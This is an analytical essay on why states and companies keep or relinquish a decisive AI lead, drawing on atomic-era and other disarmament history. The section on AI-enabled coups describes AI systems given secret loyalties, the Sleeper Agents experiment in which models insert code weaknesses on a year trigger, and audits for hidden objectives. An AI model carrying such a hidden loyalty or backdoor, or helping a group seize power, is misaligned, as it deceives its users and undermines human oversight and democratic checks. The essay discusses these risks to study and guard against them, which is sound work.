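A leader that keeps its capability this year can still give it up next year. If it gives the capability up now and regrets it, its rival may take advantage before the leader can rebuild. Waiting is therefore attractive to a leader that expects to learn more about the safety of its systems or about its rival.

Suppose the leader thinks the rival is as likely as not to honour the 70/30 deal, and expects to find out within a year. Relinquishing now is worth 0.60 on average, and holding throughout is worth 0.68. The leader could also wait a year and relinquish only if the rival proved trustworthy. If only 2 of the 15 percentage points of risk came in the first year, waiting would be worth about 0.683, slightly more than holding throughout. If 10 of the 15 points came in the first year, waiting would be worth only 0.655, because the leader would already have run most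 of the risk before relinquishing.

The leader can use this argument to justify delay every year, because there will always be something more to learn. Meanwhile, customers, armed forces and whole industries may come to depend on the capability. A leader that sincerely plans to give it up later may then find it harder to do so, particularly if its lead has grown.

Holding on to a capability also closes off some options. Nobody can undo a disaster or take back weights that a thief has copied. A leader whose rival is catching up may also lose its chance of a good deal, because an offer to give up a capability is worth little if the rival will soon have it anyway. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the danger is mostly in the future and the lead is stable or growing.

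### Trusting oneself more than a rival

The example so far assumes that relinquishing the capability removes the danger, but the rival might go on to build it too. If the leader thought that this would bring a 40 percent risk of disaster, an equal split would be worth only 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 to it, and it would keep the capability unless it thought the risk of doing so exceeded 62.5 percent. A leader can therefore admit that its AI is more likely than not to cause a disaster and still refuse to relinquish it. Similarly, in Tan's model of pre-emption, an actor that expects its rival to be more reckless has a stronger reason to act first.

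A holder may trust its own aims as well as its competence. A government may think that it would use superintelligence to protect its citizens and that its rival would use it to rule the world. It could be right, and courts, elections and a free press give outsiders some reason to trust one holder more than another. But almost every holder will think well of itself, so the belief alone is weak evidence that a holder can be trusted. People who did not trust themselves with a powerful capability would also have been less likely to build it.

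A holder that keeps a capability because it trusts itself must also trust its successors. Voters replace governments, boards replace chief executives, and companies buy each other, so the first holder's character matters less the longer the capability lasts. This gives the holder a reason to limit what its successors can do, though it could do so without giving the capability to a rival.

### People who gain from keeping the capability

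People within a state or company may gain or lose separately from the organisation. Powell models a state with two factions. The faction in power must give the other a minimum share of the state's resources to prevent a coup or civil war, and it keeps the rest. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in power, it may choose war even when the country as a whole would do better to settle.

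The same reasoning can apply to relinquishing. Suppose that the group in charge of the leading country gets 80 percent of the country's share of the stakes while it stays in charge, and 20 percent if another group replaces it. It expects a 90 percent chance of staying in charge if the country holds on to its AI, and a 60 percent chance if the country relinquishes it. Its expected payoffs are:

- from holding, 0.68 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.50
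- from a binding 70/30 deal, 0.70 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.39

The group rejects a deal that would benefit the country, and this time the rival's honesty makes no difference. The group would accept only if the deal gave the country about 90 percent of the stakes, but the rival would offer at most 83 percent, because above that it would do better if the leader kept its lead. Even a small threat to the group's position can ruin the 70/30 deal, since the group rejects it if giving up the lead lowers its chance of staying in charge from 90 percent to below about 86.5 percent.

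Staff, investors and government agencies also have an interest in keeping a lead. Employees may own shares in the company or have careers that depend on working at the frontier. Many investors expect a return that only a lasting lead could provide. An intelligence agency or a military command might owe part of its budget and influence to an AI system. All of these groups can oppose giving up a system in good faith. The people who use it every day know its benefits best, and their superiors naturally ask them what would happen without it.

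These interests don't always favour keeping the lead. Employees who think a system is dangerous may resign or warn the public, and investors, like everyone else, lose their money in a disaster. Financial losses are also easier to compensate than most, since a government could pay shareholders but would struggle to make up for a general's or chief executive's lost influence.

### Fear of what follows

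People who have used power over others may also think it is no longer safe to give it up. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, Pericles tells the Athenians that their empire is like a tyranny, and that taking it may have been wrong but letting it go is dangerous.

In the AI example, a leader that expected revenge might think its rival would leave it only 20 percent of the stakes instead of 50. It would then keep its lead unless the risk of disaster exceeded 75 percent. How much a leader fears revenge should depend on what it has done. A country that has kept a powerful system in reserve has given others less reason for revenge than one that has used it to spy on them, ruin their industries or threaten them. A leader that uses its power against rivals to stay ahead therefore has more reason to fear falling behind.

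Officials may have more to fear from giving up a lead than their countries do. A peace settlement could treat a country generously and still allow courts to try the officials who ordered illegal attacks or surveillance. Those same officials may decide whether to give up the lead. A guarantee of their safety could remove this obstacle, but it is another promise that others would have to keep after the officials had lost their power.

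### Testing the argument

The leader's refusal in the worked example depends on the assumptions, which the next table varies one at a time. It shows how high the risk must be before the leader accepts an equal split, and how sure the leader must be that the rival will keep its promise before accepting the 70/30 deal at a risk of 15 percent.

| Assumption | Risk above which leader accepts an equal split | Confidence needed in the 70/30 promise |
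|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37.5% | 90% |
| Value rises with the square root of the leader's share | 21% | 41% |
| Holding costs 10% of the stakes | 25% | 40% |
| Leader values the rival's gains half as much as its own | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that the lead fades to a 60/40 split | 29% | 47.5% |

At a 15 percent risk, none of these changes alone makes the leader accept an equal split, but any two of the last three together do. The case for refusing is therefore less robust than it appears in the original example, although each change has its own limits.

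The square root in the table represents diminishing returns. A rich country would gain much less from moving from 50 to 80 percent of the world's wealth than from moving from 0 to 30 percent. A leader that sees the stakes this way cares more about avoiding a disaster than about getting a larger share. But if it also fears that a rival could destroy it once it gave up its lead, the same caution is a reason to keep the lead. Diminishing returns favour giving up the lead only if the leader can count on a tolerable outcome afterwards.

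The effect of shared disaster risk depends on what the leader believes. If it puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, as in the surveys that Gan cites, holding is worth 72 to 76 percent of the stakes, so it would refuse a 70/30 deal even if the deal were binding. A rival that took the danger more seriously could offer more. If the rival put the risk at 30 percent, it would expect only 14 percent of the stakes from letting the leader hold, and would concede up to 86 percent. The risk gives the leader a reason to relinquish only if it believes that doing so would make the world safer. If several other developers were about to build the same system, giving it up would do little to prevent a disaster.

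A leader that holds on to its capability has to guard its weights against spies, and its rivals may respond with sanctions, sabotage or a military build-up. In the example, an equal split would be as good as holding if these losses came to 18 percent of the stakes. However, Powell shows that high defence costs can also lead to war, because a state may prefer to fight once in the hope of eliminating the threat rather than pay for its defence forever. An AI leader could similarly be tempted to disable its rival instead of making a deal, so that it no longer had to guard its lead.

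A leader may also care what happens to others. At a 15 percent risk, it accepts an equal split if it values the rival's gains at least 55 percent as much as its own. But a generous leader could instead keep the capability and share the benefits. Bostrom considers a leader that uses its advantage to replace national rivalries with a fair and representative world government. He is not sure there would be a cogent moral objection if nobody was hurt and the intention was to benefit everybody.

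That choice would require rivals to trust the leader's promises. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because, as Bostrom recounts, the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The offer failed, though Reagan may have been sincere. Good intentions do not solve the commitment problem unless the other side can see them and expects them to last.

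Finally, the leader may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important, including the hydrogen bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The gap between the first country and the next ranged from about 1 to 60 months, and none of these leads allowed its holder to dominate the other permanently. Bostrom replies that a very fast improvement in AI could be over before a follower a few months behind caught up. He adds that a follower too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them.

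A leader that doubts its lead will bring a decisive advantage can give it up more easily, because it has less to lose and less to fear from a rival that gets the same capability. But a lead that brings only 60 percent of the stakes is still worth keeping when the risk is low. And a leader that thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely may still be unwilling to accept even a small chance that a rival will gain one.

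### States, companies and individuals

All of these reasons can apply to states, and the commitment problem affects them most because no court can force the great powers to keep a bargain. States also have the most to lose from misjudging a rival, since their security is at stake as well as their income. But a state has more reason than a company to consider the harm a disaster would do to its own population.

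Unlike rival states, companies in the same country can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and their government can order all of them to give up a capability at once and compensate their shareholders. Their main reasons to keep a capability are profit, the interests of staff and investors, and the belief that they are more careful than their competitors. The commitment problem still applies when a competitor is abroad. A company also may not have the final decision. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project they think is close to superintelligence. If one succeeded, the capability would belong to a state, and the reasons states have for keeping a capability would apply.

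Wealth has strongly diminishing returns for individuals, since a billionaire can hardly spend a second fortune. Office and status are harder to divide, and fear of prosecution is personal. But few individuals control a frontier system alone. If an engineer or chief executive has had enough and resigns, the system remains. Everyone with a copy of the weights must cooperate to relinquish it, and one person who secretly keeps a copy can undo the effort.

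## When states have given up powerful weapons and when they have kept them

If the reasoning about leaders and rivals is right, we should expect a state to keep a weapon when giving it up would put the state at a rival's mercy, and to be more willing to give up one it hardly needs. The best historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, because the United States formally offered to end it.

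### The American plan for international control

Scientists worried about an atomic arms race before the first bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this idea became official American policy within two years. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan to carry it out. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, chaired the group. It included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

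In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. Much of the work of producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes is also needed to make a bomb, so only a country's word would stop it from going on to make one. They cited an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Countries would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

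The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a national plant was for, because a country would break the rules merely by operating one. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could take over the plants on theirs. The scheme was conceivable only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

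The plan became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its last section says that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years in any case, and proposes ending the monopoly in stages. The United States would share general theory first, then industrial know-how, and the design of the bomb only at the end. Atomic plants would remain on American soil throughout, so the country would still be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Even though they sincerely wanted international control, they did not ask the country to give up its lead before it had some other protection.

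### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that no great power be able to veto the punishment. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. A country asked to "relinquish any winning weapons", he said, needed "more than words to reassure it".

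Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. Under it, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the United States stops making bombs | At a stage left open | Once international control works | When the treaty takes effect |
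| What happens to existing bombs | Left vague | Disposal once control works | Destruction within three months |
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with private firms mining and refining uranium | National governments |
| Who deals with violations | Other countries, alone or together | Great powers, without a veto | National courts and the Security Council, with a veto |

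In the hardest dispute, Baruch wanted control to work before the United States disarmed, and Gromyko wanted disarmament first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought Baruch's order was unfair. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal this information at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, bombers and bases. American planners would also have learned from the survey where to attack. If the United States had then abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union could not have made the information secret again.

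Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it knew anything reliable about the Soviet programme. It would have kept its engineers and could have built new bombs, so it would not have given up the capability entirely. But it was rapidly sending its soldiers home, and it relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

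Baruch spent most of his effort on the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

The Soviet position moved a little. In July Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to a news report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for its silence on control, and Stalin let him propose permanent inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes their telegrams, cautions that neither man necessarily wanted an agreement. The new bodies would have been part of the Security Council system,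 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union was expected to veto it, and it had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history.

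### Whether either side meant it

Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Many historians think Baruch was only weakly committed to any agreement, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite one view that he designed his version as propaganda. They suggest that Baruch and his advisers expected American dominance to last for decades and so preferred no deal to further concessions. Truman was interested at first but lost hope by mid-1946, as Soviet pressure on Turkey and other countries convinced him that concessions would not work. Twelve days after Gromyko's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

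In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he never slowed it for the talks. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. A more generous American offer would probably have failed too.

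The episode therefore only partly supports the idea that the commitment problem stops states in the lead from giving up weapons. As that idea predicts, both governments refused to make an irreversible first move in return for a promise. But the commitment problem concerns deals that both sides want, and Stalin probably did not want this one on any terms he could have obtained. A simpler explanation is that the United States valued its bombs and the Soviet Union was determined to have some.

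### Why the United States did not attack

Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive attack to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war.

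American leaders had practical reasons to hold back. The United States had about 7 bombs in January 1946, although one war plan assumed 196, and only 13 at the end of 1947. Its planners did not know where most of the important targets were. Soviet troops would probably have overrun Europe and parts of Asia and held them for at least a year. The American public was tired of war, and striking first went against what the military historian Gentile calls a powerful American ideal.

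American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium, and he kept this effort secret, so few people could question his estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

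Powell's condition for preventive war fits this restraint fairly well. War would have been very destructive, and the shift in power looked slow and distant. Better intelligence might have made war more likely by showing that the monopoly was about to end. Talk of preventive war grew after the Soviet test. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* presented the argument for it, that American superiority would never again be so great, and the argument against it. The government chose to develop the hydrogen bomb instead, and tested it in 1952.

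### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government completed six bombs, mostly during the 1980s. It feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, and Cuba had tens of thousands of soldiers in nearby Angola. The government had little prospect of winning a war with six bombs. It planned to keep others unsure whether it had the bombs, then reveal them privately to Western governments in a crisis, and finally test one openly if those governments still refused to help.

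Most of the danger to South Africa had passed before it dismantled its nuclear bombs. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa agreed to the independence of Namibia, which it had ruled for decades. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, as communist governments were falling across eastern Europe, and soon ordered engineers to dismantle the weapons. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

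South Africa disarmed first and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check afterwards. The inspectors compared years of production records with the remaining enriched uranium and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa had given up its weapons, but it kept most of this uranium, the material that is hardest to make, under international supervision.

De Klerk said South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat had receded and keeping them would have prolonged its isolation. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which won the 1994 election. If so, distrust of its successor gave the government a reason to disarm that an actor expecting to stay in power would not have.

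### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, along with the missiles and bombers to carry them. Newspapers called this the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian troops guarded many of the weapons, and the government claimed a right to block any launch, but officers in Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine could not have fired the missiles without them.

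Ukraine might in time have gained real control of the nuclear weapons on its territory. It had factories that built long-range missiles, and some specialists thought its engineers could get around the codes within a year or two. But it had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and the missiles were designed to hit targets in the United States, not in a neighbouring country. An attempt to seize control could also have provoked a Russian attack, and Ukraine would have lost Western support while its economy was collapsing.

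In return for Ukraine giving up its warheads, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and cancelled some of its debts, and the United States paid for much of the dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. None of them promised to defend it. If someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they agreed to take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

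Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Much as in the theory, the stronger country broke its promise after the weaker one handed over its weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day attack. But nobody knows whether Ukraine could have built a working deterrent or survived the attempt, and the promises it received were probably the best it could get.

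### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and later built up a stock of them. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited research to defence. The army had destroyed the stock by 1973. Nixon asked for nothing in return and acted more than two years before any treaty existed.

President Nixon had several reasons to think the United States was safer without biological weapons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them, and the country could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. A technological leader may gain by stopping work on a weapon that would be more useful to those behind it than to itself.

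The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

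Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had no comparable programme, and Nixon had sincerely renounced such weapons. But in 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that CIA staff had defied his orders and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

The Soviet deception did little visible harm to the United States, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If biological weapons had been decisive, Nixon's decision would have left his country exposed for about two decades without its knowledge.

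### Whether anyone gave up a decisive lead

The table compares the three cases of giving up with the American atomic monopoly.

| | American atomic bombs, 1945–49 | South Africa | Ukraine | American biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the holder give them up? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were they decisive against the main rival? | Perhaps, with more bombs and more time | No | No | No |
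| Did the holder still face the threat? | Yes | Much less | Yes | Yes |
| Could the holder use them? | Yes, in small numbers | Yes, but mainly to attract Western help | Not without Moscow's codes | Yes, but unreliably |
| Could others verify disarmament? | Only with very intrusive inspection | Yes, from records and uranium | Yes, by counting warheads | Barely |
| What did the holder receive? | No agreement | Less isolation and access to nuclear trade | Promises, fuel, debt relief and aid | Nothing at first, then a treaty its rival broke |

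None of the three holders that disarmed gave up a decisive lead over its main rival. They gave up weapons that they could not use or had little use for. The level of threat explains only part of why some states disarmed and others did not, since Ukraine and the United States disarmed while they still had powerful rivals. Verification was not essential. Nixon went ahead with almost no verification because he thought the country could withstand being deceived.

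The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to an exception. The United States was building a fleet that would probably have overtaken Britain's, and it had the money to stay ahead. It offered to scrap 30 large warships, including 15 under construction, and accepted equality with Britain in the largest ships. However, the United States did not yet have this lead, Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and few Americans expected a war with Britain. Each navy could also count the other's battleships, and a country that broke the treaty would have needed years to build new ones. Even so, the treaty is evidence that a state can give up a likely lead when the lead is expensive, war with the rival seems unlikely, and cheating would take years.

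### How far the comparison reaches AI

Only one of these cases involves a weapon that might have become decisive, and it could have ended differently with another leader in Moscow or a different crisis. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from how the decision makers reasoned rather than from the result alone. They also had far fewer studies of Soviet decisions to draw on than of American ones. Nobody has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so we have no direct evidence of what its holder would do.

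AI differs from all of these weapons in its commercial value. A company that deletes its best model may lose most of its income, whereas a government saves money by scrapping a bomb. Most AI developers are also private companies, which a government could order to stop, while nobody could have ordered the United States to stop in 1946.

Verifying that a developer has given up an AI model is much harder than verifying disarmament in Ukraine or South Africa, because the model's weights can be copied. Ukraine's warheads left by train, and neither side could keep a copy. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the amount of uranium produced with the amount that remained, but copying a model's weights leaves no shortage for an inspector to find. The consultants of 1946 faced a similar difficulty with knowledge, so they put the design of the bomb last in their schedule and relied on control of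 uranium instead.

The danger was also easier to see in 1946, when everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that people may have to govern AI before it has caused any comparable disaster. Agreement may be harder without such a shock. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did then.

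Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, further warheads add little to its safety, so it can accept limits on their number. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If there is none, a leader in AI has less reason than a nuclear power to settle for equality.

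## How a lead concentrates power inside a country or company

A state that keeps its AI lead to protect itself from a rival must also settle who inside the country controls the technology. This matters more than it did with the atomic bomb, because AI can help a president tap telephones, run a ministry or win an election, and a bomb could not. Software that breaks into a foreign army's networks will also work against an opposition party or a court. The few officials or executives who control the country's best systems may gain as much power over their colleagues and fellow citizens as the country gains over its rivals.

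### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers need other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and patrol the streets, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some of the soldiers deliberately moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the decree within hours.

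A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose each person who knows of the plot has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The plot stays secret 90 percent of the time if 10 people know, 37 percent if 100 know, and 0.004 percent if 1,000 know.

Company staff have a similar power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff helped a chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so their power does not always limit the person at the top. Their threat depended on the company needing them, and it would be much less effective if AI did most of the research.

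AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would take away their power to refuse. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so one decision in training can replace thousands of separate decisions by individuals. If a plotter gives an unlawful order, the whole force may refuse it or carry it out, depending on whether the developer trained the model to refuse such orders or simply to obey.

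### How a small group could seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

In one scenario, a head of government openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The systems must be good enough to do these jobs, and the people who could object must let him install them. He may not need to deceive anyone, since a commander-in-chief can plausibly say that military systems should follow the commander's orders. He also does not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

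The main check on this route is to build military and government systems that put the law above any one person's orders and refuse to help with a coup. A legislature could also require several officials to approve dangerous commands, and the state could buy its systems from several suppliers. These rules have to be in place before the systems replace people. Even then, it would be hard to decide what is lawful, perhaps within minutes, when the head of government has chosen the lawyers.

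The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its AI systems. The systems would behave normally for customers until they had an opportunity to help the head seize power. For this to work, the loyalty must survive the customers' tests, the army or government must use the systems in important roles, and the head must be able to tamper with training without colleagues noticing. Such tampering becomes easier if AI does most of the training work. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to the models it helps to train.

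Experiments suggest that a model can be trained to hide behaviour, and that auditors can sometimes find it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Auditors therefore need much more access than customers normally get. A plotter with help from advanced AI could also hide a model's loyalty better than these researchers hid the behaviour they trained, so companies need to protect the training process as well as test the finished model.

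The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable models. A few executives or officials could put thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design while everyone else used weaker models. To succeed, they would need models far enough ahead to overcome defenders who outnumber them and have models of their own. They would also need enough chips to run the copies without colleagues questioning how the chips were being used.

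A company can make it harder for a lead to concentrate power by logging all large uses of its models and letting nobody, including the chief executive, use a version without safeguards. Legislators, courts and several parts of government could also have access to models of similar strength. Such access conflicts with the usual way to protect a lead, which is to let as few people as possible use the best system. Sharing the system with a few chosen institutions would give away less than publishing it, but every added user gives foreign spies another person to steal it from.

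### How a race weakens the checks

Secrecy keeps information from a country's own legislators as well as its rivals. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. The plant made plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman learned the full details of the project only after he became president.

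Project Meridian is a Pentagon panel on how to maintain the US military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded companies that sell to the military. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's closed meetings and records. In November 2026, a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order does not open the meetings to the public.

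Racing also leaves less time for safeguards. If a thorough audit for secret loyalties takes two months, a company with a three-month lead would lose most of that lead by doing one. An army that expects its rival to hand decisions to machines may hand over its own decisions before the legislature has settled whose orders the machines should follow.

Leaders may also claim emergency powers, and judges are reluctant to overrule them on national security. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. This reluctance has limits, since the Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. Wars usually end, but if an AI race has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, powers that a government takes for the duration of the race could last indefinitely.

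Invoking a foreign threat can make any check on power look like help for the enemy. Opponents of California's AI safety bill, for example, warned that it would benefit China. Officials who invoke such a threat may be sincere, but they often control the secret information that others would need to judge their claims. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, partly because it would endanger democracy at home.

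### One project or several

A government could end the race between its own companies by merging them. That would remove much of the pressure to cut corners, but it would leave one organisation with all of the country's best AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off.

A merger might reduce racing less than it seems. Teams within one project can still compete, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Competition also has some benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

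The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project could also suffer from bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to justify stopping it while it was ahead.

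A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, though it would also attract more determined spies. Forethought expects such a project to protect model weights better against minor thieves than against China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

The effect on the concentration of power is easier to predict. With no Western competitor, few outsiders would have the expertise to discover a secret loyalty in the project's models. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everybody else would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president, who could give one project more attention than several. The government could limit the project's legal powers and require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But without competitors, the project wouldn't need to sell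 good models to survive, so it would do so only as long as somebody enforced the rule.

Forethought concludes that merging is probably harmful on balance, but stresses how uncertain this is. It reaches this view partly because its researchers believe the risk of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, so a merger could reduce that risk by at most 10 percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as such a disaster, a merger that raised the chance of dictatorship by more than 10 points would be a mistake. Merging could remove far more risk in Gan's main scenario, where three racing labs have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a common rule cuts it to 6 percent. A merged lab that followed the same rule would remove 69 points of risk, if no foreign rival kept up the race.

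Separate companies also check each other best when their capabilities are close. A company two years behind may be unable to detect a secret loyalty that the leader has built into its AI, or to defend a government against the leader's hackers. Yet in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous, because a leader with a large gap has more room to be careful.

Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. One public project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with several companies. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. Forethought also suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which would limit its lead without removing it. In *The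 International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought considers a project run by several governments, any of which might notice and resist another's attempt to take it over.

Some people favour merging AGI projects now because they think a merger is inevitable and want to design it well. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

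### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can limit what its own government does with its AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US defence department for use on classified networks. In January the department asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic refused to let the models be used for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. In their public statements, the two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

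Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to drop the limits. He called the last two threats contradictory because the government would be treating the same company as both dangerous and indispensable.

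The government chose the label, and on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

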